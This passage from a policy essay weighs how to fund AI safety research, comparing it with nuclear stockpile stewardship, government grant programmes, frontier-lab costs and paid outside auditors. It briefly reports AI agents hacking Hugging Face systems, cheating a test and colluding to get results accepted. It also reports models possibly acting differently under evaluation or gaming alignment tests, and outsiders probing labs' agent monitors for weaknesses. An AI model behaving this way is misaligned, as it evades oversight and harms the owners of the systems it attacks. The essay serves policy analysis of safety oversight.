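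Legislators had several reasons to start paying for this research. The funding was part of a bargain over the treaty to ban all nuclear tests, which the United States signed in 1996. Senators who doubted the weapons would stay reliable wanted a well-funded alternative to testing. Jeff Bingaman, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, which is home to two of the laboratories, told Government Executive (1998) that the country could keep confidence in its weapons without tests, but only with "significant effort and bipartisan congressional support".

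*The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the cost of stockpile stewardship at $4.5 billion, well above the Cold War average for comparable work, and attributes the increase partly to politics. Members from states with nuclear sites led important committees, policymakers had no informed independent review, and arms-control groups mostly tolerated the expense because they wanted the test-ban treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the spending continued. By then, the programme's laboratories, employees and supporters in Congress probably protected it better than the original argument for it did.

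Legislators have some of the same reasons to fund AI safety research. The possible harm is enormous, ordinary tests can't rule it out, and officials need expert evidence before they can rely on the technology.

However, the comparison fails in other ways. The government owns its nuclear weapons and has decided to keep them, so it must pay somebody to check them. Private companies own the leading AI models, and a government can leave the checking to those companies or require them to pay for it. The weapons research is also part of the cost of having weapons, and it isn't pure safety research by the definition used here. It takes up about 16 per cent of a $20.4 billion weapons budget, and few legislators would vote for it if the country had no warheads.

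The technical problems differ too. The laboratories study a small number of designs that change slowly. A modern weapon has about 6,000 components, and according to the National Academies, a test ban restricts only the nuclear part, so engineers can test the rest freely. AI developers may run as many tests as they can afford, but they replace their models every few months, and nobody can list all the situations a model will meet. Bengio and colleagues add that an advanced system might behave differently when it is being evaluated.

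Even this programme has to compete with weapons production. In 2026 the head of the nuclear agency told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on making weapons.

### Five billion dollars for using AI

The US government can also find money for AI research quickly when it wants to. On 22 July 2026 it announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies, including grants, data and research facilities. The Energy Department had already chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Dahlkamp, 2026, *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*).

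The announcement sets out 18 scientific challenges, such as finding treatments for childhood cancers, planning the electricity grid and speeding up the design of nuclear weapons parts. None of them is about making AI systems safer, so any safety research would be a by-product.

The White House didn't say over how many years it would spend the $5 billion, so the pledge can't be converted to a yearly figure. Much of it isn't new money. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that it will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal science funding is due to fall in 2027. The administration could therefore redirect billions of dollars to a priority without a larger research budget. It could have done the same for safety research, and $5 billion would have paid for CAISI at its present size for 500 years.

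## Whether a larger public budget would pay for a frontier lab

Known British and American programmes pay outside researchers $36 million to $72 million a year for alignment, robustness and assurance work. A hundred times that would be $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion a year, more than the US government now spends on all non-defence AI research. Even if all of it went to one lab, that lab's budget would be smaller than Anthropic's costs, though it might be enough to stay a year behind the leaders.

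| Cost of a lab in 2026 | £1 million grants needed a year | Covered by ten times the money | Covered by a hundred times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything Anthropic does | 39,000–44,000 | 0.6–1.4% | 6–14% |
| Research alone | 17,000–27,000 | 1–3% | 10–31% |
| Staying a year behind | 280–5,800 | 5% to all of it | 46% to all of it |

### Replacing 39,000 grants

AISI's Alignment Project funded about one applicant in 13. At that success rate, a lab would have to submit more than half a million applications a year to cover Anthropic's costs. Even the cheapest follower lab would need about 280 grants of £1 million, while the Alignment Project made 60 grants to the whole field, most of them under £1 million. These grant numbers use the earlier exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound.

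A government that wanted to fund a lab would use one large award instead. The Pentagon has already signed agreements of a suitable size. Air Street Press' *The state of AI 2025 August* (2025) lists ceilings of $200 million each for Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, each equal to about 150 grants. But the companies may receive less than that, and the agreements don't pay for safety research.

The American national laboratories are a better model. The Energy Department owns the buildings and equipment at places like Los Alamos and pays a contractor to run them for years at a time. For AI, a government would buy or lease the data centre and pay a lab's staff to do research in it. The government would then take on the long computing contracts that a company funded by yearly budgets could not safely sign. Legislators would still vote on the money every year, but they find it harder to close a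 laboratory with thousands of local jobs than to cancel a round of grants. A lab funded this way would be closer to a state laboratory than to an independent company.

Some research needs a big team with shared tools and computers, which sixty separate projects can't assemble. But nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. The Alignment Project's £27 million funded sixty attempts, drawing on fields as different as auction theory and physics. A single lab would probably try fewer, and its researchers would tend to overlook the same problems.

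This objection gets weaker as the budget grows. A funder with $50 million a year has to choose between many small projects and one large one, but a funder with $5 billion could award 500 grants of £1 million (about $670 million in total) and have more than $4 billion left for a lab.

### How much good research is waiting for money

AISI rejected at least 740 applications to the Alignment Project. Funding all of them at the average award of £450,000 would have cost about £333 million ($446 million), which Anthropic spends in about three days. Many of the proposals were presumably weak, and funding only the 41 that AISI shortlisted but turned down would have cost about £18 million ($25 million). The good work that went unfunded would have cost between $25 million and $446 million, and I expect the figure is much nearer $25 million.

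The best reply is that a bigger fund would attract better and more ambitious proposals. Researchers are unlikely to propose a £50 million project to a £27 million fund, and many people who could do safety research have comfortable jobs doing something else. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, shows how fast a good organization's plans can grow. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. The commitments may cover several years, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

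People may be scarcer than money. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR, other independent groups and the labs' own safety teams feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They struggle to build tests fast enough and to do all the assessments companies and governments request. Money can fix part of this, but it takes years to train someone who can choose a good research question, notice when a result is wrong and supervise newcomers.

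If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including overheads and some computing, a hundredfold budget would employ roughly 7,200 to 14,400 people. With one experienced leader for every six researchers, the field would need 1,200 to 2,400 leaders. If it starts with 101, one for each proposal on AISI's shortlist, and the number doubles every two years, reaching that target would take seven to nine years. The starting figure is certainly too low, since many senior researchers work at frontier labs or didn't apply. But hiring them away from the labs wouldn't increase the total number of safety researchers.

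AI agents could loosen this limit. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing certain tasks that would take people weeks. If agents can do much of the programming and run the experiments, a small group with good judgment could usefully spend far more on computing. Frontier labs would earn some of that money by selling access to their models, as ordinary AI suppliers rather than as safety labs.

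A frontier lab could easily spend a hundredfold increase straight away. At $107 million a day, Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 would use up $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion in 34 to 67 days. Being able to spend money this quickly makes a lab attractive to an official who must commit a large budget before the financial year ends, but it is not evidence that the money would buy more safety there.

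### Owning a frontier model

If safety researchers need to train their own frontier models, the relevant cost is the $23 billion to $36 billion that Anthropic will probably spend on research in 2026. If they can use other companies' models, useful projects cost thousands or millions of dollars.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues for owning frontier models. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, in which case researchers with smaller models couldn't study them. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In "debate", for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer, which doesn't help if neither can argue well. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow, because one that works on a small model may fail on a large one. And if large models are dangerous,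 the evidence most likely to persuade people will come from studying them.

Anthropic recognized that a company training frontier models for safety may speed up the development of dangerous ones. *The Checklist*, a plan by an Anthropic researcher, also treats keeping up with the frontier as part of preparing for safety work.

Anthropic's current Frontier Safety Roadmap covers a wider set of jobs, including security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company wants rapid improvements in all four and expects many of its goals to need large efforts across the whole company. That is a reasonable description of what a frontier lab has to do, but it is weaker support for the claim that safety researchers need one. A company has to protect its models from theft and stop customers from misusing them, but a research group with no valuable models or customers could skip most of that work.

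Anthropic has also started giving outsiders much of the access that its 2023 argument seemed to reserve for a lab's own staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and question the staff. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to a six-member METR team.

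### What outsiders have found

Outside groups produced important results in 2025 and 2026 without training a frontier model. In March 2025 METR published a way to measure AI progress by the length of tasks models can complete. Its researchers timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, then tested whether AI agents could finish them. The length of task that the best agents completed half the time had doubled about every seven months. The study needed access to many companies' models, which an independent group might have found easier to get than a single lab would have.

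In 2026, METR staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to watch their own AI agents for misbehaviour. One person spent three weeks on Anthropic's system. Two people, one from METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both tests uncovered new weaknesses. At a salary of $300,000 a year, the six person-weeks spent on the OpenAI test would cost about $35,000 in pay.

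Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, a trial assessment of whether AI agents inside these companies might start operating outside human control. METR graded incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it had done to hide this. METR and Redwood also investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on a test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the results.

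All of this depended on somebody else paying to build the models. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them, as the finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used donated credits. A company can also limit what outsiders see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing and has since offered METR better terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

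Those are good reasons to give outside researchers a legal right of access, but weaker reasons to build a public lab for tens of billions of dollars, because a law requiring access would cost far less. Outsiders with enough access can test models, investigate incidents and inspect a company's safeguards. They can also try new training methods on models whose developers publish the weights, as TrojAI's testers did. Owning a frontier model matters most for changing how the newest systems are trained, since a company is unlikely to let outsiders experiment on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's argument is strongest for that kind of research, where access alone might not be enough.

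### What labs spend on safety

As partners, Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity to evaluate frontier AI. This is the clearest recent figure for a lab's own safety spending.

If Anthropic spends its share evenly, that is $200 million a year, or roughly three to six times all the known public money for outside safety research in Britain and the United States. It is less than 0.4 per cent of what Anthropic will probably spend in total in 2026. The company's total safety spending must be higher, because the $1 billion is for evaluation and doesn't include most of the work on making its models safer. The $1 billion is also expected rather than already spent, and "building capacity" could include recruiting and training as well as research.

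### Making companies pay

Governments can create demand for safety work without paying for it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The companies have each agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, they must also announce how they will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

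Financial audits work in a similar way. Companies that sell shares to the public have to pay accounting firms to check their books, which supports a large profession, while taxpayers pay only for the regulator. If all six companies spent as much on evaluation as Anthropic expects to, the market would be worth $1.2 billion a year, 17 to 33 times the public money for outside research. This estimate is probably too high, because Nvidia mainly sells chips and the other companies may choose cheaper audits. Even $1.2 billion is only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's costs, so winning every audit contract would not pay for a frontier lab.

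A frontier lab would be a poor candidate for contracts to evaluate other companies' models. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A rival lab would have an interest in the result, and few companies would let a competitor watch their next model in training. A lab that sold no products would have less of a conflict, but it would still compete with those companies for staff and computing power.

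Consulting and assessment firms are more likely to earn the money. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's work at Anthropic. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks. METR can do the same kind of work but won't take a fee from the companies. Some evaluators have become politically controversial. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on groups with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and that has funded much AI safety work.

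Paying your own auditor creates a conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) says in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation.

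Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better than paying evaluators directly, but that neither yet exists. A levy could provide such funding, and there is a precedent in the fees that American national banks pay to the federal agency that examines them. A levy of 1 per cent of Anthropic's costs would raise $520 million to $590 million in 2026, at least seven times the public money for outside research. The company would pay the levy, but the government would choose and hire the evaluators.

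For now the demand depends on promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no date to finish by, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a small job. O'Brien and Miller reported that President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from seven companies in 2023. Some of those commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do it. The new accord is more definite, and the White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

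### Research that nobody would order

Accountants can check a company's books against established rules, but AI auditors have much less to check against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the objection that people are planning to verify and audit safety claims before anyone knows how to measure them. There is no settled method for determining whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

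Somebody has to develop better methods, but an audit client has little reason to pay for them. If a company funds a reliable test for deception, its rivals can use it too, and the company's own model may be the first to fail. The client also has no use for a theoretical result that takes ten years to become practical. In 2023, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* asked the US government to increase funding for evaluation research because rigorous, standardized tests take a lot of time and money to develop.

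Charities already pay for some of this. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Charities can move quickly, without a vote in Congress. AISI cancelled its second alignment round within months of promising it, but a foundation can change its priorities just as suddenly, and it can't require a company to give outsiders access. A levy could fund research that no company would commission, provided the government didn't have to spend all of it on audits.
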